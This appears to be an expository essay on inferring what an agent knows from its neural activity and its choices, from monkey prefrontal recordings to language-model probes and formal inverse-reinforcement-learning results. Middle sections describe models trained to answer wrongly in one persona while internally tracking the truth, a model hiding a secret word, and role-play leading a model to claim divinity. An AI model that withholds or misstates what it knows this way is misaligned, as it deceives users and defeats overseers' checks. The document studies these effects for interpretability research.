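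### Two questions about the same dots

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) trained two macaques, A and F, to watch moving red and green dots and then look at one of two targets. A cue before the dots indicated whether to report their main direction of motion or their main colour. The strength of each varied at random, so the same dots could require opposite eye movements under the two cues. Both monkeys learned to choose by the relevant property and largely ignored the other.

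Mante and colleagues recorded activity in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps select eye movements. Individual neurons responded to a mixture of motion, colour, cue and choice. The researchers therefore treated each monkey's pooled activity as a point in a high-dimensional space and used regression to find a direction for each of these variables.

In the recordings, motion moved the activity along the motion direction by a similar amount whether or not the motion was relevant. This fits badly with a widely held theory, which predicted that the brain would filter out irrelevant evidence before it reached this region. In monkey A, strong motion during the colour task affected the activity more than moderate motion during the motion task, although only the moderate motion had much influence on the monkey's choices. The directions for motion, colour and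 choice were also nearly the same in both tasks. The cue mainly changed the position of the activity along a separate context direction.

This is close to a network that stores the hazard, the value and a number for caution, in that the total state changes with the instruction but the representation of the situation changes very little. But the signal for irrelevant evidence was somewhat weaker than the signal for relevant evidence, and in monkey F the colour signal was so similar to the choice signal that the researchers could not rule out early filtering. The analysis also averages over many correct trials and combines neurons that were mostly recorded in different sessions, so it can't show how well the activity on a single trial represented the dots.

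### How the cue selects the evidence

To find out how a cue could select evidence without removing the rest, Mante and colleagues trained an artificial recurrent network on a similar task. The network accumulated evidence along a line attractor, a row of stable states that runs from one choice to the other. A pulse of evidence pushes the state off this line. The network's own dynamics then carry it back, but perhaps to a different point, and the shift along the line is

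shift = s·i,

where i is the push and s is the selection vector, which summarises the dynamics. A nonlinear network can have a different selection vector in each context even though its weights are fixed, because the cue moves it to a different region of its state space.

For example, let the three coordinates of the state stand for choice, motion and colour, and let a pulse of motion be i = (0, 1, 0) in both tasks. If s is (1, 1, 0) in the motion task and (1, 0, 1) in the colour task, the pulse shifts the choice by s · i, which is 1 in the motion task and 0 in the colour task.

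Later work supports the finding that irrelevant evidence reaches the prefrontal cortex, but complicates the explanation. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) found in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* that the region encodes both relevant and irrelevant evidence along several dimensions. These representations also change over time, so describing motion evidence with a single fixed direction is a simplification.

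Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, trained rats on a similar task with sounds, in which a cue made either the location or the frequency of the sounds relevant. Both properties could again be read from frontal cortex in both contexts. Pagan and colleagues also showed that a cue can select evidence in more than one way. For any one property, let Δ be the difference between the contexts and a bar the average over them. Then

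Δ(s·i) = s̄·Δi + Δs·ī.

The first term comes from a change in the input and the second from a change in the dynamics. In the example above, only the dynamics change.

A very small change in the input can have the same effect. Suppose the selection vector is (1, 0, 10) in both tasks. The last coordinate now stands for another direction, to which the dynamics are very sensitive. A motion pulse of (0, 1, 0.1) shifts the choice by 1, and a pulse of (0, 1, 0) doesn't shift it at all. The two pulses are equally strong along the motion direction, and their total lengths differ by only half a percent. Similar signals along the motion direction therefore don't prove that the cue left the input unchanged.

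The monkey recordings do not show which of the two happened. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted two kinds of model to them. Models with different dynamics in each context performed as well as models with subtly different inputs. Pagan and colleagues found that individual rats used different combinations of mechanisms, though all performed the task well. They also found that the usual ways of training artificial networks produce only a small part of the range of possible solutions. The resemblance between Mante and colleagues' network and the monkeys is therefore weak evidence that the monkeys used the same mechanism.

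The evidence could still be read out when the animal acted on something else, and that finding has held up. It is less certain that the cue left the encoding of that evidence unchanged.

### Alice and Bob

The monkeys had no reason to give a wrong answer about the dots, while a language model can learn to answer the same question correctly in one role and incorrectly in another. Researchers can therefore ask whether the model still represents the correct answer when it gives the wrong one.

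In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a plausible but wrong rule when it contained "Bob". In addition problems, for instance, Bob accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high. Alice and Bob still agree on some questions.

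Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. With Alice, the correct answer is also the answer the model gives, so a probe could learn to predict either one. With Bob, the two can differ. Probes on the middle layers usually still predicted the correct answer, while probes on later layers were less reliable and sometimes predicted the model's answer instead. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer where a probe's above-chance performance on Alice prompts was at least 95% of the best achieved at any layer.

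They measured success by the share of the performance gap that a probe recovered:

(AUROC of the probe − AUROC for Bob) / (AUROC for Alice − AUROC for Bob).

The figures for Bob and Alice come from final-layer probes trained to predict each character's own answers, but these probes and the method being tested are all scored against the correct answers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between Bob's and Alice's scores. In a harder test, where it was trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for Bob and 0.87 for Alice.

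The correct answer could still be read from the final layer, even though probes transferred less well between roles in later layers. When the researchers fitted a new probe to that layer on prompts with Bob, using the correct answers as labels, it reached an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice. But a probe fitted to one role could miss the answer in the other. Probes trained on Bob's answers didn't simply follow the model's output on prompts with Alice, which suggests that Bob's wrong rule also remains readable when the model answers correctly.

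The transfer does not depend on the model reading the question before the name. In the addition problems, the name comes after the sum, so the model has processed the sum before the role can make any difference, which could make the transfer trivial. But in the questions about the sentiment of reviews, the name comes first, and the best method still recovered 92% of the gap in the harder test, compared with 81% for addition.

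However, training may have favoured a shared representation, because each model still had to answer correctly for Alice. A model trained only to make Bob's mistakes might stop computing the correct answer. The main experiments also restricted how much fine-tuning could change the weights. Without that restriction, the best method's score in the harder test fell from 76% to 69% (both figures exclude the largest model).

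Later researchers have used models like these to test ways of recovering information that a model does not state. *MechELK* (2026) includes quirky models among its benchmarks, and *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an extra persona inside the model to reveal what the model knows, instead of fitting an external decoder. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to hint at a secret word without saying it (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, 2025). They could recover the word both from the model's internal activity and by methods that used only its inputs and outputs. So other questions may still elicit a fact that a model leaves out of its normal answers.

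### Factuality during role-play

Chatbots often take on a role without any special training, simply because the conversation suggests one. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied what happens to a direction for factuality in this case. They used the chat model Gemma 3 27B and wrote yes-or-no questions with known answers. For each question q, they gave the model both possible answers in turn and recorded its activations as it processed the word "Yes" or "No". A linear probe φ then scored how factual each answer looked, and the researchers added up the differences:

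margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)].

The margin is positive when the probe separates true from false answers correctly and negative when it has them the wrong way round.

Lampinen and colleagues trained a probe only on questions without any earlier conversation. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of the real answer. After two examples, the probe's margin was negative, meaning that it scored false answers above true ones. The probe may have detected which answer was appropriate rather than which was true. When they added opposite-day prompts, labelled with the true answers, to the training data, the resulting direction tracked the truth whether or not the model was supposed to reverse it.

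They then tested this more robust direction in two role-play conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, it promotes the spiritual power of chakras and finally describes itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's answers changed in a similar way.

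| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

Both conversations were existing scripts that the researchers replayed as if Gemma had written them. A conversation that Gemma took part in itself had a similar effect. The reversal appeared in every layer from which factuality could be read reliably. It was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and largely absent in a 4-billion-parameter version.

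### A changed belief or a changed direction

Other results make it unlikely that the conversation had persuaded the model that the claims about chakras were true. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin switched back and forth with the side the model was speaking for. The margin in the chakras conversation partly recovered when the researchers added a final exchange in which the model criticises its earlier replies. Science fiction stories had much less effect than role-play, even when they described a conscious language model. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations adapt to the role the model is playing, rather than reflecting a more fundamental change in its knowledge.

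If so, the direction may always have represented what is true according to the current role, rather than truth itself. The table shows how three properties apply to the true answer in different cases.

| Case | Factually true | True according to the role | Expected as a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any question, no conversation | yes | yes | yes |
| Any question, opposite day | yes | yes | no |
| General question during the chakras role-play | yes | yes | yes |
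| Chakras question during the chakras role-play | yes | no | no |

The probe's training data included only the first two cases, which rule out "expected as a reply" but can't distinguish "factually true" from "true according to the role". The reversal in the last case fits the role rather than the facts. On this reading, the direction meant "true according to the role" throughout, and the researcher had mislabeled it "factually true".

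It remains unclear whether Gemma also represented the real answers during the role-play. It may have done so despite the negative margin, because a probe that is consistently wrong separates true from false answers as well as one that is consistently right. But after the chakras conversation, the model got every question about chakras wrong, so the true answers were exactly those that the role rejected. Even with a new probe trained on these questions, we could not tell whether it had detected the truth or the reverse of the role's opinion.

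A better test would use a role that, like Bob, is right about some questions on a topic and wrong about others. Mallen and colleagues' results show that a model trained to play such a role can keep a separate representation of the truth. It is an open question whether this also holds for roles suggested in a conversation.

The two studies also reached different conclusions about contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way of finding a truth direction with few or no labels. It looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. Mallen and colleagues found that CCS probes rarely switched to following the model's output when the name changed. Lampinen and colleagues found that after a long conversation CCS probes often did worse than chance, sometimes even on general questions. So a method that is stable across two trained roles may not be stable in a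 conversation.

The effect of adding a direction can also depend on the earlier conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found another direction, read just before the model answers, that makes "Yes" more likely when there is no earlier conversation. Adding it after the chakras conversation made "No" more likely, while after the consciousness conversation its effect was much the same as with none. This direction differs from the one that measured factuality, which the researchers read only after an answer was already in the text, so they can't say whether the factuality direction influences what the model says.

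### What a system prompt changes

Most chatbots receive their role from a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that comes before the user's first message. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 20 system prompts to 17 chat models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each of 100 user requests, they used CKA to compare a model's activations with and without the system prompt. They defined penetration depth as the share of layers in which the average CKA fell below 0.95.

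| Type of system prompt | Average penetration depth (14 smaller models) |
|---|---|
| Persona, such as a Shakespearean actor | 50.3% |
| Output format | 44.5% |
| Subject area | 26.2% |
| Safety | 7.3% |
| Minimal instruction | 4.9% |

Models with a greater average penetration depth also tended to produce more varied answers under the different prompts, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.761 across the 17 models. Because this correlation is between models, it does not show that the prompts with the greatest penetration change a given model's answers most. It is also consistent with large changes in output alongside little change in CKA. In SmolLM2, a small model with a penetration depth of 4.2%, the answers differed by 0.493 on a scale based on overlap in wording. In OLMo 2, which had the greatest depth at 68.8%, they differed by 0.683.

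The researchers also found that a linear probe could identify the type of system prompt at every layer, with an average accuracy of 97.8%. They conclude that models register safety instructions without deeply acting on them. That conclusion does not follow from a high CKA, because adding the same vector to every representation leaves CKA unchanged. In the network that stores a number c for caution, changing c from 2 to 0.5 alters what the network does, and a probe can read c perfectly, but CKA stays at exactly 1.

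The requests covered factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions, where a safety prompt usually requires nothing unusual. Its effect might be larger on harmful requests. Usama and Chang also report that restrictive safety prompts and a prompt that removes all restrictions have almost the same CKA profile across the layers. But the profile shows only how much each layer changes, so the two kinds of prompt could push the activations in opposite directions and still have the same profile.

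An intervention provides some evidence that the changed layers matter. When the researchers replaced the activations in the five most affected layers with those from a run without the system prompt, the format of the model's answers to coding requests changed. Replacing the five least affected layers had a smaller effect in 16 of the 17 models. I would partly expect this difference, because replacing activations that have hardly changed is a smaller intervention.

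A low CKA doesn't show whether an instruction changed the model's representation of the situation, because the model could represent the same facts about a request in both roles and differ mainly in how it prepares to phrase the answer. Persona prompts that called for a more unusual style tended to have a greater effect, from 36.2% for a kindergarten teacher to 61.2% for a Shakespearean actor.

### Transplanting a persona

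Copying parts of a model's state from one run to another can show which parts carry a role. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*. The model replied to a user whose sourdough starter had died, either as a terse, experienced nurse or as Priya, an anxious graduate of a coding course. While the model answered as the nurse, the researchers replaced its stored keys and values with those from a run in which it answered as Priya.

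They measured how far the copied values had moved from the nurse's towards Priya's, and how far the activations at layer 28 had shifted in the same direction. They also counted expressions typical of Priya, such as "um" and "oh no". To detect repetition, they divided the number of different words by the total number.

| Replaced layers | Value alignment in those layers | Shift at layer 28 | Priya's expressions per 100 words | Share of different words |
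|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–20 | 0.89 | 3.83 | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| 21–31 | 0.84 | 4.09 | 10.5 | 0.39 |
| All | 0.87 to 0.94 | 3.96 | 24.8 | 0.65 |

Replacing the middle layers and replacing all the layers shifted the activations at layer 28 by nearly the same amount, but the resulting texts were very different. The first produced fairly varied text in Priya's style, while the second produced repetition such as "three months, three months, three months". Replacing layers 1 to 8 also gave a high value alignment (0.91), but the text contained almost none of Priya's expressions, and the activations at layer 28 stayed on the nurse's side.

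Sun and colleagues conclude that similarity between representations is not enough to predict how strongly a persona will show in the text. The values are a poor test of this because the researchers copied them, which fixed their similarity to Priya's in advance. Layer 28 is a better test, but even there we should expect the texts to differ, because the three interventions leave different keys and values in the other layers.

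The copied keys and values also contained information about the words Priya had already produced, which alone could have made the model continue in her style. In a control experiment, both runs processed the same generated words and differed only in the system prompt. Replacing the middle layers still shifted the activations at layer 28 by 3.60 towards Priya, so the stored state contained information about the persona beyond the words already generated.

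The evidence about behaviour is weaker than that about activations. It comes from one pair of personas, one user message and ten short replies for each intervention. Priya's typical expressions are mostly hesitations and apologies, so replies could look more like hers simply because they are becoming incoherent. Sun and colleagues tried to repeat the test with a more fluent persona, but stopped because simple features such as text length were enough to tell the examples apart.

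## Inferring what an agent knows from what it chooses

Few people who have to judge an agent can read its activations, let alone copy them from one run to another. They see only what it does. A pedestrian who watches a delivery robot drive onto ice will probably conclude that it hadn't noticed the ice. Written out in full, her reasoning is:

1. The robot drove on.
2. It wanted to deliver its parcel undamaged.
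3. Any robot that wanted this and knew about the ice would have stopped, unless something interfered.
4. Nothing interfered.

So the robot did not know about the ice.

Suppose an agent wanted G and chose X. Any agent that wanted G and knew K would have chosen Y instead, and nothing interfered, so the agent did not know K. If the premises are true, the conclusion must be too. McDowell's argument about kindness is a similar contraposition, but he needs no separate premise about goals because he treats the wanting as part of the perception. The pedestrian does need a premise about what the robot wanted, and she has only seen it drive on.

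### One action, several explanations

A single action is weak evidence of what an agent knows if chance plays a part in the choice. A common model of choice multiplies each action's expected utility by a number α, which measures how reliably the agent picks the better option, and then applies the softmax function to get the probability of each action. If stopping is worth 1, driving on is worth 0 and α is 2, an agent that knows everything relevant still drives on 12% of the time.

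*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) builds this rule into a program that jointly infers a person's beliefs, preferences and biases from their path to a restaurant. One of the biases is a weakness for immediate rewards, where a reward at delay d counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which counts for only $55. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days, so someone with this bias plans to wait for the $110, then takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

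In one example, a person sets off along the shortest path to a vegetarian café but turns off on the way and eats at a doughnut shop, even though another branch of the shop was closer to where they started. Perhaps the person didn't know that the closer branch was open, preferred the branch they went to, or was heading for the café and gave in to temptation. Only the first explanation involves ignorance. Under the second, an observer who assumes that any doughnut shop would do is wrong about the person's goal. Under the third, temptation interfered with the person's plan to eat at the café.

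Evans and colleagues asked 31 participants to explain this path without telling them anything about the person's knowledge or tastes. The participants and the program agreed on the three most likely explanations, and beliefs and preferences rated higher than temptation. In another experiment, participants rated temptation highest after learning that the person knew all the relevant facts and had chosen the café twice before. So the same path supports different conclusions depending on what an observer already knows about the person's beliefs and preferences.

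The premise that anyone who knew K would have chosen Y is also easy to overlook. It assumes that the agent has a good deal of further knowledge and can plan with it. A robot may know about the ice but not know that its tyres slip on it, or it may expect a cyclist to hit it if it stops. It may also fail to work out what to do. When Sobotka and colleagues added an opponent's likely behaviour to a language model's prompt, the model's payoffs did not consistently improve.

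### Ignorance or indifference

Agents A and B from the earlier example both store a situation's hazard and value correctly, but A gives the hazard four times as much weight as B does. Two more agents show a limit on what we can infer from choices. Agent M misses the hazard because it always stores 0 where A stores the hazard, though it has the same readout as A. Agent N neglects the hazard by storing the correct number but giving it no weight. Each agent acts when its score is positive, and we again write situations as (hazard, value).

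| Agent | Stored hazard | Readout | (1,1) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (3,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | value − 2 × hazard | −1 | 1 | −2 | −5 |
| B | correct | value − 0.5 × hazard | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| M | always 0 | value − 2 × hazard | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| N | correct | value | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

B, M and N make the same choices in the first three situations. All three act in (1,1), where A doesn't, so the pedestrian would conclude that all three had missed the hazard, although only M had.

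In (3,1), a more dangerous situation, B stops while M and N still act, which distinguishes B from the other two. But no situation of this kind can distinguish M from N, because both of their scores equal the value in every situation. M and N would act equally often even if they chose at random according to their scores.

Telling the agents about the hazard can distinguish M from N. If the message corrects M's stored value for the hazard, M's score in (1,1) falls from 1 to −1 and M stops, while N's score stays at 1. But the test works only if the agent believes the message and treats it as information. A language model might take "there is ice ahead" as a hint to stop, in which case even an agent like N would appear to have been ignorant of the hazard.

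A researcher could also offer information and see whether the agent wants it. Suppose an agent with A's readout faces a value of 1 and thinks the hazard has a 25% chance of being 1 and a 75% chance of being 0. Acting is then worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5 on average. If the agent could check first, it would act only when the hazard was 0, which is worth 0.75 on average. It should be willing to give up to 0.25 to find out, while N should give up nothing.

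Whitmeyer (2024), in *Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?*, proves a general result about such offers. A finite number of comparisons between sources of information is enough to identify which of an agent's actions could ever be best, and which beliefs would make each of them best. The proof assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly and maximises expected utility. The offer also wouldn't expose M as defined here, because M treats the hazard as certainly 0 and so expects to learn nothing.

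The most direct test is to probe the numbers each agent stores. A probe can read the hazard from N's numbers but not from M's, so N resembles the earlier robot F, which stored whether there was ice but did not use that information. Whether we should say that N *knows* about the hazard depends on whether it uses this information for anything else, such as answering a question about the path.

### Any goal can fit any behaviour

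An observer could not tell M from N by watching them for longer. This follows from a general result that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The result holds even if the observer already knows an agent's entire policy π and exactly how its environment works.

They describe an agent by a reward function R, which assigns a number to every action in every state, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the agent if

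p(R) = π.

They write about people, whose planners contain all their biases and errors, but the mathematics applies to any agent with a policy. For every policy π and every reward function, there is a planner that produces π when given that reward function. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always output π.

Three of the pairs they construct would explain a robot that drives onto ice as follows.

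| Planner | Reward for driving on | Reward for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent: drives on whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

The robot's choices can't rule out the implausible explanation that it hates driving on ice and always does what it hates, because all three pairs predict exactly the same behaviour.

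Armstrong and Mindermann raise a serious problem for anyone who hopes that simplicity alone will reveal what an agent wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. All three pairs in the table need little more than a program for the policy itself, so they are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. Any sensible pair also has a reversed version of similar simplicity, in which the reward has the opposite sign and the planner changes it back. Parts of this argument are informal, and it depends on using a reasonable programming language.

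M and N are two such pairs. M's reward function counts hazards but its planner leaves them out, while N has a sound planner and a reward function that doesn't count hazards. An observer who prefers simpler explanations might even choose N's pair, which has no planning flaw to describe, and would then be wrong about M.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer must make assumptions about the planner or the reward that cannot come from observing behaviour. The program by Evans and colleagues can infer more because it assumes that people roughly pursue what they value and fail only in a few specific ways.

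An artificial agent's training reward may not supply the missing information about its goal. Levine (2026) cautions in *Math for AI Safety* that agents often don't adopt this reward as their own goal, especially in environments that differ from the one they trained in.

### Beliefs and preferences in choice data

Economists have a similar problem when they estimate what people want from a series of their choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review models in which the probability of an action depends on Q(s, a), the total reward that a person expects after taking action a in state s. With softmax probabilities,

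Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = σ log(π(a|s) / π(a′|s)),

where σ measures how noisy the choices are. Choice frequencies therefore reveal differences between the values of actions, although not the values themselves.

Choice frequencies can correct a hasty judgment about what an agent knows. When Robot G chose at random according to its scores, it stopped about 12% of the time on clear ground and 27% of the time on ice. With σ = 1, the formula puts the score for stopping 2 below the score for driving on when the ground is clear and 1 below it on ice, so the ice must have raised the score for stopping by 1. A pedestrian who saw the robot drive on once would think it had missed the ice, but counting its stops over several hundred trips would show that the ice had an effect.

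The size of the effect still doesn't show how strongly the agent believes in the hazard. Suppose an agent's score is value − c × q × hazard, where c is the weight it gives to hazards and q is the probability it assigns to a reported hazard being real. Agent B has c = 0.5 and q = 1. Another agent has the same weight as A, c = 2, but thinks only a quarter of reported hazards are real, so its q is 0.25. It has the same score as B in every situation. From either agent's choices, we can infer only that c × q is 0.5. If we know from elsewhere that c is 2, we can work out that q is 0.25.

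Rawat and Rust point out that explaining an agent's policy generally involves more unknowns than the policy can determine. For instance, with four states and two actions, a policy has four free probabilities, one for each state. Explaining it takes 33 numbers: eight rewards, 24 free transition probabilities (the agent's beliefs about where each action leads) and a discount factor.

Economists make up for this with assumptions. A common one, rational expectations, is that people's beliefs about what will happen match the true probabilities. It can't be used to detect ignorance, because it assumes that the person isn't ignorant.

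Choices where the goal is hardly in doubt are better suited to this purpose. Rawat and Rust cite research on professional tennis players, who decide where to aim each serve. Researchers can reasonably assume that a player making this decision wants only to win the game. If they also place some restrictions on the form the player's beliefs can take, they can estimate how the player thinks the direction of a serve affects the chance of winning.

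### What success requires an agent to know

Researchers can recover much of what an agent has learned if they know its goal and it does well under many different conditions. Levine describes a theorem of this kind that Richens and Everitt proved in 2024. In it, an agent makes a decision in an environment of variables that cause one another. Researchers intervene on these variables, for example by fixing one or hiding some from the agent. They tell the agent about the intervention and record its new policy.

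An agent's regret under an intervention is the utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. If its regret is at most δ under every intervention in a large family, its policies determine an approximate causal model of everything in the environment that affects its utility. The model's error grows roughly in proportion to δ when δ is small. If regret is zero, the policies determine the causal relations and probabilities exactly. This theorem assumes that the researchers know the agent's utility function and that the agent's decision doesn't change the variables that affect its utility. Some unusual environments are exceptions.

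The proof uses the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a doctor chooses between two treatments without seeing a variable that affects one of them. Treatment 1 never works when the variable is 0, and treatment 2 cures half of all patients whatever the variable is. Researchers set the variable to 1 with probability α, tell the doctor what α is, and gradually increase it. If the doctor switches from treatment 2 to treatment 1 at α = 0.625, the two must be equally good at that point. If treatment 1 cures a share x of the patients for whom the variable is 1, then 0.625x = 0.5, so the doctor's choices imply an estimate of x = 0.8.

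Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related theorem for agents that carry out instructions with several steps. The agent receives a goal and must be able to achieve any goal with up to n sub-goals, at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Its policy then determines every transition probability P, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

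√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose a robot slips on 20% of its attempts to drive down an icy ramp, and δ = 0.1. For n = 10, the error in the inferred slip probability can be as large as 0.20, so we can learn little about the risk from the policy. The maximum error falls to 0.06 for n = 100 and 0.019 for n = 1,000. For accuracy, long goals matter more than a high success rate. Even for an agent that is guaranteed only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.057 at n = 1,000.

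The observer again looks for a switch in what the robot tries to do. The robot has to drive down the ramp 100 times, and it can meet its goal either by slipping at most r times or by slipping more than r times. Its behaviour reveals which of the two it is trying to achieve. If it slips 20% of the time, it has a 54% chance of slipping more than 19 times and a 56% chance of slipping at most 20 times. A robot that plans perfectly will therefore try for more than r slips when r is 19 and at most r slips when r is 20. An observer who finds the switch there can infer a slipping rate of about 20%.

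The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, where the agent can observe every state and reach any state from any other. But the method can work even when an agent falls short of the required success rate. Richens and colleagues tested agents that failed completely at some goals in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error was still low, and it shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

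Richens and colleagues prove, however, that an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes can be perfect at its task while its choices place no limits on the transition probabilities. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce the desired result, but not how likely that result is. Similarly, an observer who sees only whether a robot stops or drives on cannot determine the probabilities behind its choice.

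Both theorems concern how an environment works rather than what an agent noticed on a particular occasion. In the 2025 theorem, the agent can see the entire state, so it can always see whether there is ice. The observer learns how the agent expects ice to affect its driving. The theorems don't show where in a network this information is or whether the agent plans with it. Richens and colleagues say they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

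More importantly for the pedestrian, the theorems let us infer knowledge from success, but not ignorance from failure. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with an accurate model of the world may still fail because it plans badly. Their method might miss knowledge that a probe could find.

A variant of the 2025 theorem does reveal mistaken beliefs. It assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, rather than in reality. The same test then recovers that model, including its errors. If the robot on the ramp switches at r = 5 instead of r = 20, it believes that it slips about 5% of the time. But this variant still assumes that the agent can plan and that nothing interferes, and observers must also know the agent's goal to use the test. The pedestrian example relied on the same premises, and observers need independent reasons for accepting them.

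### Choices in a single environment

Researchers who observe an agent in only one environment may not be able to tell what it believes, even if they know its goal and its judgment is perfect. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) demonstrates this with a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments. In its training environment, the system correctly predicts the results of both treatments and always picks the one with the better expected result. Researchers want to know what it will choose for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level.

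Two different causal models of the patients fit everything anyone could observe in training. Their equations give the following average health outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Situation | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, both models | 0.4 | 0.6 | Treatment 1 |
| Fixed blood pressure, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 | Treatment 1 |
| Fixed blood pressure, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 | Treatment 0 |

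The models can differ because only 40% of the patients in training had that level of blood pressure without the drug. The training data contain no information about how the other 60% would respond at that level, and the two models predict different responses for them. A system that has learned the first model will choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and one that has learned the second will choose treatment 0, even though the two systems have acted identically until then.

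Past behaviour does provide some information. Bellot and colleagues calculate that the system's expected advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 for the new patients must lie between −0.4 and 0.8. Without any data, it could be anywhere between −1 and 1. More generally, researchers can rule out a choice if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of an alternative. This is more likely if the new condition was common in training, or if researchers have also observed the system in other environments.

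Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system learns that some part of its environment has changed, but not how, its earlier behaviour can't rule out any choice it might then make. Behaviour also can't show whether, according to the system's own model, a patient would have fared differently as a member of another group. And if researchers know nothing about how the system's real goal relates to the outcome they measure, they can't predict its choices in the new environment.

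These results are compatible with Richens and Everitt's theorem about interventions. The medical system's behaviour in one environment does not determine which causal model it has, but the interventions the theorem requires would test it in exactly the cases where the two models disagree. A few well-chosen changes to the environment therefore reveal more about what an agent has learned than many further observations under the same conditions.

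### How much a choice proves

The pedestrian's argument is valid, but in practice she will be unsure of her premises, so it helps to treat the robot's choice as evidence and measure its strength. Suppose a robot that knows about the ice and wants to protect its parcel drives on 5% of the time, while one that lacks either the knowledge or the wish drives on 95% of the time. If she is certain that the robot wants to protect the parcel, driving on is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times as likely if the robot doesn't know about the ice as if it does. If she initially thought the robot was equally likely to know or not know, she should now be 95% confident that it didn't know.

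Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the robot doesn't care about the parcel, whether or not it knows about the ice. A robot that knows about the ice then drives on with probability

0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.32.

Driving on is now only about three times as likely if the robot doesn't know as if it does, so her confidence that it doesn't know should be 75%. A moderate doubt about the goal has removed most of the evidence's force. Doubts about the robot's planning or about interference weaken it further in the same way.

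A poor choice is good evidence that an agent doesn't know a fact when observers can separately establish the other assumptions behind that inference. The agent should have shown in similar situations that it pursues the goal and can plan well enough to act on the fact when it has it. It should also make the same poor choice repeatedly, so that chance is an unlikely explanation. If it then chooses well as soon as someone tells it the fact, most alternative explanations are hard to maintain. But the agent may still have had the information all along and started using it only because of the message.

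Good choices are often better evidence, because an agent can fail in many ways but has comparatively few ways to keep succeeding without the relevant information. However, the choices have to change with the fact itself, not just with something that often accompanies it, as grey winter light accompanies ice. If a robot stops on ice and drives on across wet paving, in all kinds of light, something inside it must distinguish the two surfaces. The robot might not represent ice as such, since it could, like agent E, keep only a single score for each situation.

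Internal evidence is most useful when an agent's choices can't settle what it knows. It can distinguish M from N, and it can show that information was present before anyone told the agent, which a change in behaviour after the message can't show. Researchers have also measured gaps between belief and action in language models, so it is risky to assume that an agent will act on what it has registered. When a probe detects a fact in a model that then chooses badly, the pedestrian's conclusion is in doubt, even if she can't tell which premise is false.

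A probe of an agent's internal representations doesn't show what the agent wants, and it can miss a fact the agent knows. The evidence that an agent doesn't know a fact is therefore strongest when the agent has a well-established goal but keeps choosing badly, chooses better once told the fact, and showed no sign of it beforehand at any layer or position where probes find it in similar agents that choose well.
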